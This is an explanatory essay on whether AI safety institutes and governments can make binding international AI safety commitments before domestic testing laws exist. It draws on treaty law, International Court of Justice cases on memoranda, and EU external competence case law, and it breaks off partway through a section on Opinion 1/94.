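# Whether AI regulators may enter international safety commitments before domestic rules exist

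## AI bodies, international commitments and missing domestic rules

International AI safety commitments are promises that governments, or agencies within them, make to one another about how they will test, monitor or restrain advanced AI systems. Some are treaties, but most are memoranda between ministries or joint statements that leaders issue at summits. Since 2023, governments have made many of these commitments while their own AI laws were unfinished or did not exist. Most of the legal questions this raises are older than AI, since states have often signed international agreements before passing the domestic laws to carry them out. The AI safety institute is a new kind of public body, with extensive international work but very little legal power at home.

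Canada shows the difficulty of entering international commitments before domestic rules exist. On 21 September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The 22 signatories want companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also want governments to coordinate common standards. Three weeks later, Canada and the United Kingdom announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that they would share information on frontier models and explore coordinated evaluations. Neither country has a law that requires developers to have their models tested.

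Britain's AI institute relies on companies agreeing to supply the models it tests before release. In September, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The same month, the institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

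Suppose the British side asks Canada for a firmer, written promise that developers will test every frontier model before Canadians can use it. Goodwill is enough for the October arrangement but not for this promise, because it concerns the conduct of companies, most of them American, that have no obligations to the Canadian institute. Someone in the Canadian government may well have the authority to sign. Whether that person can do so before Parliament has passed a testing law is a separate question from what the signature would be worth to the British side.

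### What the AI bodies are

The term AI body covers any public body that regulates, tests or sets standards for AI, whether or not it can make rules. The six discussed below are those of the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and South Korea. None of them can make binding law in its own name. Five can only test, advise or help write voluntary standards, while the European body also takes part in enforcement. Each is part of a larger institution. This matters legally because a directorate inside a ministry does not normally have obligations of its own to a foreign state, so any binding promise it makes is its government's.

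The European AI Office had international tasks before the EU adopted its main AI law, the AI Act. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office within the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Negotiators had reached a political deal on the Act in December 2023, but it was not adopted until June 2024. The Commission wanted preparations to start at once, so the decision took effect in February. Under Article 7, the Office contributes to the Commission's cooperation with other countries and international organisations, and to the implementation of international agreements on AI rules. Nothing in the decision lets the Office conclude an agreement, and it must work in line with EU positions and in coordination with the member states. Within the EU, it helps to prepare guidance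 and secondary rules, which the Commission then adopts.

The Office differs from its counterparts in its enforcement powers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found evaluation bodies in eleven of the jurisdictions they studied, and only the European one can act on what it finds. The AI Act provides for supervision of models already on the market, enforceable by fines.

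The UK AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think highly of its technical record but point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill.

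The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists functions including helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. CAISSI must also represent US interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A foreign institute seeking a joint promise of compulsory testing would be negotiating with an agency whose instructions conflict with that aim.

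It is also unclear who directs CAISSI, which gives foreign partners some reason to ask who can speak for it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, says that the centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An October report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described a plan to move three senior officials there outright.

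Canada and Australia set up their AI institutes within government ministries, and South Korea put its own inside a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute. British officials still call Canada's the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but Schwab and colleagues report that it is now the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. Australia's new institute is to monitor and test AI systems and share what it learns, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. None of the three AI institutes has enforcement powers. South Korea has a binding AI statute, but the powers under it belong to the government, not to its AI institute.

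### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty normally passes through five stages. First, someone with authority gives the negotiators a mandate, which sets what they may discuss and sometimes what they may not concede. The negotiators then agree on a text, and representatives sign it. Signature often only fixes the text and shows that a government intends to proceed, although states can agree to be bound by signature alone. A party finally accepts the obligations through ratification, which the EU calls conclusion, and in many countries the legislature has to approve this first. The treaty enters into force on the terms written into it, often after a set number of ratifications, and this can be years after signature. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, opened for signature in September 2024 with ratification still to come.

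AI bodies mostly use a shorter process. On 25 May 2026 in Canberra, Narayan and the Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton signed a memorandum of understanding between their two institutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Ministries and agencies commonly use memoranda of understanding for their arrangements, and calling a text by that name does not determine whether it is binding. Under this memorandum, the institutes will share information on frontier models' capabilities, work on best practice in evaluation and perhaps exchange staff.

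The memorandum also helps distinguish the powers to negotiate, sign and implement an agreement. Institute staff can negotiate a text with foreign colleagues if their ministers let them. In this case ministers signed it, and nobody needed a new law because implementing it takes little beyond what institutes of this kind already do. If one clause instead committed both countries to have every frontier model tested before release, the same ministers might still be able to sign. But neither institute could carry out that commitment, because neither can make a developer hand over a model. Their parliaments would have to grant that power.

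Before the EU can make an international agreement on AI, it must establish that it has the power to do so. A state can in principle make agreements on any subject, but the EU has only the powers that its member states gave it in its founding treaties. This rule, the principle of conferral, applies both within the EU and in its dealings with the outside world. The EU's power to make agreements with outside states or international organisations, known as its external competence, must therefore have an express or implied basis in the treaties. The treaties do not mention AI, so if the EU wants to make an AI agreement before it has legislated on the point, it must derive the power from provisions on other subjects.

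Conferral had already come up in November 2023, in a footnote to a statement from the first AI safety summit. In the statement, a group of governments and AI companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The EU was among them, about seven months before it adopted the AI Act. The UK government, which hosted the summit, added the footnote, which defined "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting in accordance with their legislative or executive competences. The EU could therefore join as far as its powers allowed, without anyone at the summit having to decide how far that was. This was easy because the statement promised so little; they would have had to decide if it had created a binding duty to test.

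In a dualist state such as the UK, a treaty changes domestic law only when legislation gives it that effect. If the British government ratified a treaty on compulsory testing without such legislation, it would be answerable to the other parties for keeping the treaty but would have no means of making a company comply, because British courts would not enforce the treaty against the company. In a monist state, a ratified treaty can become part of domestic law without a further statute, though courts may still refuse to apply wording that is too vague. Pledges about AI safety tend to be vague, so the difference between dualist and monist states may matter less in practice.

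### Where binding AI safety law exists

Domestic rules, meaning binding AI safety law in force in the signatory's own jurisdiction, are scarce. The most detailed survey is a working paper by Schwab and colleagues, with data up to 30 July 2026. It covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law.

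A promise to test falls under evaluation, where a much smaller share of provisions is binding. Of 136 provisions, six are in binding law, and four of those six require someone to carry out a test or check. Only two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about Korea. According to the abstract, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed findings also count Korea's Article 30. The inconsistency probably arises because the article only requires firms to make an effort to have high-impact AI verified or certified, which is a rather weak duty. Korea's firmer obligations, on risk management and risk assessment, are in force and apply to developers. A Korean official could therefore cite a statute when promising foreign partners that companies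 would assess their risks, but would have weaker legal support for promising that they would test their models.

The EU's duty is clearer. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to subject them to adversarial testing, and it presumes systemic risk in models trained with 10^25 operations or more. Providers may do the testing themselves, which falls short of the September Call, whose signatories also want independent evaluation.

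The UK has no such duty, and the institute tests what companies choose to submit. The United States has binding frontier safety laws, but only at the state level. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) names California, New York and Illinois. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties concern catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The federal government, which makes the country's international commitments, has no equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, and would move the subject of the state laws to the federal level. In mid-September it was still waiting for a committee hearing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy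 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what shape a federal effort would take. Meanwhile, the federal government relies on voluntary agreements with the companies.

Leaders from eight of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey were among the first signatories of the September Call. Two of the eight, the EU and Germany, have the AI Act. According to the survey, none of the other six (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) legally requires model developers to test. Kenya has a bill, but South Africa has nothing in any of the four areas, having withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April, five months before President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call. South Korea, which has a statute, was not among the first signatories. The Call is not binding, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight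 of frontier AI models*, so none of these leaders has broken a promise. But a foreign partner can learn very little from the signatures about what the law requires in each signatory's own country.

The survey excludes defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules. Its categories are based partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than neutral categories might. It records a provision as absent when a full search found none, which is good evidence but not proof that none exists. These limits seem unlikely to overturn the main finding, given how few binding provisions there are.

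The same data help explain why governments end up in this position. In the evaluation area, 23 provisions set up institutes, testing programmes and similar capacity without requiring anyone to conduct a test. Schwab and colleagues describe the order as capacity first and obligation later. This order is defensible because a government that cannot measure a model is badly placed to write a testing law, but it means the institutes are ready to work with foreign partners well before the law is. Even the instruments that name a test mostly omit the benchmark and the result that would count as failure, so domestic rules do little to define what an international promise to "test" requires. They also argue that states can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. That may be good policy, but it leaves open what a government may lawfully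 sign if it has not yet closed them.

A legal adviser reviewing a draft commitment must first determine from the text whether it binds under international law or only records intentions. If it binds, the adviser must establish who has the power to make it. For the EU, that means asking whether the power exists before internal rules do, and then which institution signs. For the United States, it means asking what a president or an agency can promise without the Senate. The British, Canadian, Australian, South Korean and Chinese systems each need a separate answer. The adviser must then work out what other states may hold the signatory to and what, if anything, changes in domestic law. The adviser can sensibly compare signing now, signing on conditions and waiting only after answering these questions, and can then tell the minister what a government can sign before domestic rules exist.

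## Deciding whether the text is legally binding

A legal adviser has to settle first whether the text is binding, because that determines who must approve it at home and what other states can demand later. A binding agreement normally goes through a country's treaty procedure, while ministers and officials can usually agree a non-binding arrangement among themselves. If a government fails to keep a binding agreement, the other parties can accuse it of breaking international law and seek a remedy, whereas they can normally only complain about a broken non-binding promise.

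An adviser who treats a simple exchange of test results as a treaty may delay it for months. Mistaking a binding text for a non-binding one is worse, because the government may be bound by a text that nobody sent to parliament. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Memoranda of (Mis)Understandings (Part II)* (2021), states have started to adopt internal drafting guidelines to avoid creating legal obligations by mistake. Germany's legal adviser told a Council of Europe workshop that the country has such guidelines on language, form and structure.

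### What counts as a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work, defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law" (Article 2(1)(a)). A treaty can consist of one document or several related ones, and it can have any name. In *Maritime Delimitation* (2017), a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice applied this definition although neither country had joined the convention. The court treated the definition as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. The definition mentions only states, but the EU can also make agreements that bind under international law.

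Most disputes about status concern the words "governed by international law". If two AI institutes sign a licence for testing software, it may well bind them, but as a contract under some country's national law rather than as a treaty. A joint research plan that two governments write down without meaning it to have legal force is a non-binding arrangement, which is not a treaty either.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, is trying to clarify the line between treaties and what it calls "non-legally binding international agreements". *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), by the commission's special rapporteur on the subject, addresses this distinction. The commission had to shorten its session that year and could not debate the report in plenary (International Law Commission, 2025).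 Its Drafting Committee took up the rapporteur's proposals in May 2026 and adopted five draft conclusions. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), by the committee's chair, explains them. The committee describes the conclusions as elements of clarification, not rules, but they are still useful to an adviser because they show where a group of specialists could and could not agree this year.

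### How to tell whether the signatories meant to be bound

Under the draft conclusions, the test is whether the participants shared an intention to be legally bound. They can settle this by stating their intention in the text. According to Fife, a clause stating that an agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to identify their intention. The committee did not make such a clause conclusive. One view was that it should at least create a presumption, but some members worried that governments could then write what amounted to a treaty and disclaim it in one line. They also warned against inferring that a text without such a clause must be binding.

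Without an express clause, lawyers have to infer the intention from the other evidence. The committee wants them to weigh all of it together, case by case, with no single element being decisive. It postponed its own list of indicators to next year's session. Until then, advisers have to rely on the Court's judgments and ordinary drafting practice.

Deciding whether a text is binding usually starts with its wording. Treaty drafters write that the parties "shall", "agree to" or "undertake to" do something. In non-binding arrangements, drafters prefer "will", "intend to" or "aim to", and they call the signatories "participants". The Drafting Committee avoided the treaty-law terms "parties" and "conclusion" in its own text, replacing "parties" with "participants". Fife notes that the same term can have different meanings in different states' practice, so a British official who writes "will" to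 avoid an obligation should check that the other side reads it the same way.

The final clauses set out when a text takes effect and how signatories can change or leave it. A clause on entry into force suggests that the text is a treaty. A ratification clause, like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, is stronger evidence, since governments have little reason to ratify something without legal force. Start and end dates are weaker evidence, because non-binding arrangements often have them.

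Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat. An unregistered treaty still binds them, but they cannot rely on it before a UN organ. Registration is evidence that at least one government regarded the text as a treaty, and the other side's failure to object may suggest that it agreed.

A clause that sends disagreements to a court or arbitrators suggests the signatories created legal obligations, since otherwise they would have little to apply. Leaving the signatories to settle disagreements themselves is consistent with a non-binding arrangement, but many treaties also rely on negotiation. The Drafting Committee discussed the awkward case of a text with both a non-binding clause and a dispute settlement clause. An adviser who finds both in a draft should ask the negotiators which they intend.

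Lawyers can also look at conduct during the negotiations and after signature. A government that tells its parliament it has signed a treaty will find it hard to tell its partner that the text is not binding. Later conduct carries less weight where the text is clear, as the second of the three cases below shows.

### Three cases at the International Court of Justice

In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Jurisdiction of the Court)* (1978), the International Court of Justice considered whether a joint communiqué gave it jurisdiction. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had issued the communiqué when they met in Brussels in May 1975. The following year, Greece took the two countries' dispute over the Aegean seabed to the Court and cited the communiqué as one of two grounds for jurisdiction. The Court knew of no rule that would prevent a joint communiqué from being an agreement to submit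 a dispute to it. Whether this one was such an agreement depended above all on its "actual terms" and the circumstances in which the prime ministers had drawn it up. The Court found, by 12 votes to 2, that it had no jurisdiction over Greece's application. Under the Court's reasoning, calling an AI summit text a statement or communiqué does not by itself keep it from being binding.

Bahrain lost on a similar point sixteen years later, in the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). Since 1976, Saudi Arabia had been mediating the two countries' dispute over islands, shoals and a sea boundary. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed the minutes of their talks in Doha. Under the minutes, the Saudi king would keep seeking a solution until May 1991, after which the parties could submit the matter to the Court.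 Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain argued that the minutes were only a record of negotiations.

Bahrain's foreign minister said in a statement that he had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He pointed out that Bahrain's constitution required a law before any treaty on the state's territory could take effect, so he would not have been allowed to sign one that took effect at once. The Court found it unnecessary to consider his intentions. He had signed a text recording commitments that his government had accepted, some of them for immediate application, and he could not say afterwards that he had meant only a political understanding. The Court held by fifteen votes to one that the minutes created rights and obligations, because they listed commitments and did not merely summarise a discussion.

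Bahrain also argued that Qatar's conduct showed it had not considered the minutes a treaty, because Qatar had waited six months before applying to register them at the UN and had not followed its own constitutional procedure for treaties. The International Court of Justice answered that late registration does not affect validity, and that even a proven intention not to make a treaty could not override the actual terms of the minutes.

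This is consistent with a test based on intention if the intention that counts is the one the signatories expressed to each other in the text and its circumstances, not what each privately thought. The rule is harsh on a minister who misunderstands what he is signing, but without it any government could escape a treaty by producing a statement from the person who signed it, and no partner could rely on a signature.

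The dispute between Somalia and Kenya is closest to the work of AI bodies because it concerned a memorandum of understanding. In April 2009, Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's minister for national planning signed a seven-paragraph text. Each country agreed not to object to the other's submission to a UN commission about the outer limits of its continental shelf. The last paragraph provided that the memorandum would enter into force upon signature. Somalia's parliament rejected the memorandum that August.

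The International Court of Justice held that the memorandum was a valid treaty and had bound Somalia from the day it was signed. It was a written agreement on points governed by international law, and its entry-into-force clause indicated that it was binding. Kenya registered it in June 2009, and Somalia did not protest for almost five years. Somalia's planning minister also had written authorisation from his prime minister, which did not mention ratification. Somalia argued that its law had required ratification, but the Court saw no reason to think that Kenya knew this.

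Kenya persuaded the International Court of Justice that its memorandum with Somalia was binding, but gained little from this. It had argued that the memorandum required the two countries to settle their sea boundary by negotiation, and only after the UN commission had made its recommendations, which would have kept the case out of court. Under the relevant paragraph, the boundary "shall be agreed". The court read this as a duty to negotiate in good faith, not a duty to reach agreement, and found that it did not prevent Somalia from suing. So even in a binding agreement, "shall" may impose a modest duty. A treaty in which governments "shall cooperate on testing" would bind them, but perhaps only to hold serious talks.

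All three disputes were about maritime boundaries, where states have strong reasons to litigate and the texts dealt with definite legal rights. A memorandum on sharing evaluation methods gives a court far fewer definite rights to rule on. The cases are good authority on how to read such a text, but weaker evidence of whether a court would find it binding.

### When an agency is the signatory

AI bodies often sign in their own names or through their ministries, although the Vienna definition refers only to states. Hollis's *IAJC Guidelines on Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* recounts that in 2016 legal advisers from foreign ministries in the Americas asked the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal body of the Organization of American States, to study the growing number of unconventional agreements. The committee adopted guidelines in August 2020. The University of Oxford's *Binding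 and Non-binding International Agreements (as explored by the OAS Juridical Committee)* attributes them to a rise in both binding and non-binding agreements by ministries and sub-national governments. An adviser therefore cannot assume that a text is non-binding just because a ministry, rather than the head of government, signed it.

The International Law Commission's draft takes a similar approach, covering non-binding agreements by organs of government, territorial units, and agencies or instrumentalities of the state. The Drafting Committee left out private entities, so the draft does not cover the voluntary agreements between the American testing centre and AI developers. National law may decide which agencies can make non-binding agreements, but Fife reports that many states have no rules on this for bodies below the level of the state, and that some of these bodies have made agreements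 without authorisation. An agency's lack of power to make treaties is some evidence that its text is not a treaty, but it is not conclusive, because a minister or prime minister can authorise an official to bind the state, as happened in Somalia.

### The safety institutes' memoranda

The clearest text from the AI institutes is the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in full in March. Like the agreement between Kenya and Somalia, it is called a memorandum of understanding and takes effect on signature, but the rest of the drafting is very different.

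| | Kenya and Somalia, 2009 | Australia and Canada, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made between | Two governments | Two government departments |
| Typical wording | "agree", "hereby give their prior consent", "shall" | "may", "will seek to", "are expected to" |
| Taking effect | "shall enter into force upon its signature" | "will come into effect on the date of last signature" |
| Legal status | No clause | No "legally binding rights or obligations" |
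| Disputes about the text | No clause | Consultation only, with no court, tribunal or third party |

The status clause in the Australia-Canada memorandum would normally be enough to show that the text is not legally binding, and nothing else in the text contradicts it. The firmest commitments are that the departments will name contact points within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180, but these are administrative, and the drafters used "will", not "shall". The status clause excludes all legally binding rights and obligations, not only those under international law, so the memorandum is meant to be neither a treaty nor a contract. Where the departments want enforceable terms, for example on intellectual property, they can make separate licences or non-disclosure agreements.

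The planned cooperation is modest. The two sides may exchange information on AI risks and evaluations, coordinate on evaluation standards, research synthetic content and safeguards, develop testing tools together and exchange staff. The memorandum does not authorise sharing classified information or commit either side to spending money. All activities must comply with existing national law. As with the British and Australian memorandum, none of this requires an AI statute.

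Suppose British and Canadian negotiators took this template and added the stronger promise discussed earlier, that each country "shall ensure" that developers test every frontier model before release, with arbitration if either side fails. If they left the status clause in place, they would create the kind of contradiction the Drafting Committee worried about. In a dispute, Canada could cite that clause to argue that the text isn't binding, while Britain could cite the rest of the text to argue that it is. It would be sensible for them to choose between the clause and the promise and delete the other, since neither government would gain much from a promise if they first had to litigate whether it was binding.

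There is less public evidence about the memorandum that Britain and Australia signed in May. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists what the two countries "aim to" do: share information, conduct joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support the international network of AI measurement and evaluation bodies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the memorandum a pact and an agreement, while the Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton called it an "arrangement" in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. These words come from publicity material, and the two governments do not appear to have published the memorandum itself.

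Without the memorandum's text, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it has a clause on its legal status, how it deals with disputes, or whether it is formally between governments, departments or institutes. It is probably non-binding, because its aims are those of ordinary technical cooperation and Australia had used an explicit disclaimer for similar work less than three months earlier. But this is an inference from subject matter and past practice, and an adviser who had to rely on the memorandum should ask for the text.

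The same applies to the memorandum between the Canadian and Korean institutes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), a press release of 8 July, does not set out the memorandum's clauses. Part of its description matches the Australia-Canada memorandum word for word, including the promise to exchange information on "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations". Canada may well have used the same template, in which case the disclaimer is probably there too. The institutes themselves signed this memorandum, whereas government departments signed the Australia-Canada one. In the release, the Korean institute's director also described the institute as a "sherpa" and not a regulator. That makes a binding agreement less likely still, though only the text could confirm it.

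The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada may not have a separate text. The October announcement, as carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), promises work on compatible AI security standards and the use of Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports, as well as information-sharing and coordinated evaluations that the two governments will only explore. It contains no final clauses or statement of legal status. It describes the work as deepening a partnership agreement signed in 2024, but the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* does not settle the legal status either. It states that the countries "will commit to creating pathways" for sharing expertise, which sounds firm but does not define a pathway or set a deadline for creating one.

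Britain sometimes includes an express disclaimer in its international agreements. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), on an AI partnership with Ukraine, ends by stating that it "does not create legally binding obligations". The announcement of the Canadian partnership has no such sentence, but that does not make the partnership binding. Its terms are too general to suggest that either government meant to accept a legal duty, and a promise to explore something commits a government to very little.

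### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control during the UN General Assembly in September. Press lists of its 22 signatories are unreliable. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists twenty states and the EU, and both it and the Hindustan Times omit France. Because other leaders can still endorse the Call, a government that cites a signature should check the official page the same day.

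The signatories' rank does not prevent the Call from being legally binding. Under the rule the International Court of Justice applied in the case between Somalia and Kenya, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their states in making a treaty without producing special authorisation. As Canada's head of government, Mark Carney could therefore have bound Canada under international law by signing a different text.

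The Call is non-binding because of its content. It does not set out which state must do what, or by when, even where its language is strong, as in the statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, which did not sign. They urge governments to share reports of serious incidents, and ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. As the Hindustan Times points out, the Call does not specify those thresholds, create the institution or set up a global testing regime.

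The Doha minutes, by comparison, named a mediator, a deadline and a court. To turn the Call into a binding agreement, governments would have to negotiate a new text that identified the models, the tests and the states responsible for making companies comply.

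## When the European Union can make agreements before it has internal rules

If governments negotiated a binding version of the Call for Control, the EU would probably have to rely on an implied power to join it, because the EU treaties do not mention AI. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that the EU can have an implied power to make agreements on a subject before it has legislated on it. Member states often keep their own power to make agreements in such cases, and much of the litigation has been about the limits of that power.

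The leading cases are about lorry drivers, fish and river barges. Most of them concern the European Community, the EU's predecessor, but they still matter because the Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009, incorporated their results into the current EU treaties.

### Where implied powers come from

In September 1948 an armed group in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim against a state responsible for harm to its agents. The UN Charter does not expressly grant this power, but in its 1949 advisory opinion, *Reparation for Injuries*, the court held that the UN has it. The court reasoned that member states had given the UN tasks that its agents could not perform without protection, so they must also have given it the powers essential to those tasks. Budai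 (2023) points out in *The Case of Implied External Powers* that the idea of implied powers is not specific to the EU, and that the US Supreme Court has used it too.

An implied power still depends on a grant, because lawyers infer it from tasks or powers that were conferred. The inherent power that American presidents sometimes claim supposedly needs no grant from a legislature.

The International Court of Justice showed the limit of this reasoning in 1996, when it declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The judges accepted that the WHO had implied powers and could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but declined because those effects are the same whether or not the weapon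 is lawful. They also said that international organisations, unlike states, have no general competence, which is close to what EU lawyers mean by conferral. Similarly, a general wish to make AI safe would not give the EU the power to make an agreement. Its lawyers have to find a task in the treaties and show that the agreement serves it.

### ERTA: a power that follows adopted rules

In 1962 five of the Community's six member states and several other European countries signed an agreement, known as ERTA, on the working hours of crews in international road transport. Too few countries ratified it, and talks on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969, while these talks continued, the Council, which brings together ministers from the member states, adopted a regulation on driving and rest periods within the Community. A year later the Council agreed that the member states, rather than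 the Community, would finish the negotiations and become parties to the agreement. The Commission asked the Court of Justice to annul that decision.

The Council argued that the Community had only the powers the treaty conferred on it. The treaty let the Council lay down common transport rules and "any other appropriate provisions", which the Council took to mean internal measures. It added that where the treaty's drafters had wanted the Community to make agreements, as on trade, they had said so explicitly. The Commission replied that a transport policy with no external side would make little sense, since so much transport crosses the Community's borders.

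The Court of Justice (1971) agreed with the Commission about the power. The treaty gave the Community legal personality, and from this the judges inferred a capacity to make agreements over the whole field of its objectives. Its authority over a particular subject depended on the treaty as a whole and on the measures adopted under it. The transport provisions covered journeys to and from non-member countries, so applying them would require agreements with those countries. Once the 1969 regulation was in force, the Community could make any agreement on the regulation's subject matter. The member states, alone or together, could no longer accept obligations that might affect the common rules or alter their scope. The regulation also provided that the Community would enter into any negotiations needed to implement it, which made the case easier than the general reasoning suggests.

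The Commission still lost. Much of the negotiating had taken place before the Community acquired its power, and the judges thought that telling the other countries about a new division of powers so late could have wrecked the talks. The Commission had also not made a formal proposal or insisted on negotiating. In those circumstances, the member states could finish the negotiations on the Community's behalf. A government negotiating an AI agreement while EU legislation is under way could face the same change of counterpart, so it would do well to ask early who will sign.

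ERTA does not settle whether the Community could make agreements before it had internal rules. The Court found that a single regulation had both given the Community the power to make an agreement and taken that power from the member states. It also remarked that in 1962, when the transport policy was still undeveloped, the power to conclude the agreement had belonged to the member states. A cautious reader could take this to mean that the Community always had to legislate first.

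### Fish and barges: a power that comes first

Five years later, the Court ruled that the Community could have the power to make international commitments without the member states losing theirs. In 1975, Dutch prosecutors had charged several fishermen with breaking national limits on fishing for sole and plaice. The Netherlands had adopted the limits to carry out a binding recommendation under the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Convention of 1959. Two Dutch courts asked the Court whether the Community alone could make international commitments of this kind.

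*Judgment of the Court, Cornelis Kramer and Others*, which the Court of Justice gave in July 1976, starts from the Community's internal powers. The treaty's provisions on agriculture covered fish. A 1970 regulation allowed the Council to adopt conservation measures in member states' waters, and the terms on which new members joined required it to set conservation rules no later than the sixth year after they joined. The Community could therefore set catch quotas internally. It could also make international commitments on conserving fish stocks, because only rules binding every state concerned could conserve them effectively and fairly. The Council had not yet used its power to set quotas, but the judges did not see this as an obstacle.

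The Court of Justice still upheld the Dutch limits. It held that member states could make commitments under the convention and enforce them at home until the Community had fully exercised its functions, rejecting the Commission's argument that the Community's power was already exclusive. The member states' power was transitional and came with duties. They could not accept anything that would hinder the Community's later work, and they had to act jointly in the convention's fisheries commission. Once the Community started to make its own rules, they had to use all legal and political means to bring the Community into the convention.

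*Kramer* is not quite a precedent for a field without any EU law, because the Community had already adopted fisheries regulations and had a deadline for adopting more. Opinion 1/76 goes further toward allowing agreements before internal rules exist. A member state or an EU institution can ask the Court for such an opinion on a planned agreement. If the opinion is negative, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the treaties.

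The agreement in Opinion 1/76 was about surplus barges on the Rhine, the Moselle and the connected Dutch and German waterways. A fund would pay carriers to take vessels out of service temporarily, using contributions from all vessels on those waterways. The Community could have set up such a scheme for its own carriers alone. But Swiss vessels had long used the same waterways under old guarantees of free navigation, and the scheme could not fully work without them. The Community had no rules on taking barges out of service, only a regulation proposed by the Commission, which the Council would adopt when it concluded the agreement.

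The Court of Justice (1977) held that when the treaty gives the Community an internal power to attain an objective, the Community can make the international commitments necessary for that objective. The case is stronger if the Community has already used the power, but it can also adopt the internal measures at the same time as the agreement. The answer to the adviser's question has therefore been fairly clear on this point for almost fifty years. The treaties must confer an internal power, but the EU need not have used it.

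The agreement failed anyway because of how the fund was organised. Representatives of individual states would have run its supervisory board, and the Commission would have provided only a chairman without a vote. One member state would have had no place on the board, and five states, including Switzerland, would have had special weight in its decisions. The Court of Justice found that this arrangement weakened the Community's institutions and changed the relations between its members. It also objected to a plan for its own judges to sit on the fund's tribunal, since the same questions could come before them twice. The EU can't use an international agreement to rearrange its own institutions, even when it has the power to make the agreement.

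### The limits in Opinion 1/94 and Open Skies

In Opinion 1/94, on the agreements that created the World Trade Organization, the Commission extended the reasoning of the barge case. It argued that if an agreement was necessary to achieve a treaty objective, only the Community could make it, even without internal rules. On that basis, it claimed exclusive power over the agreements on services and intellectual property.

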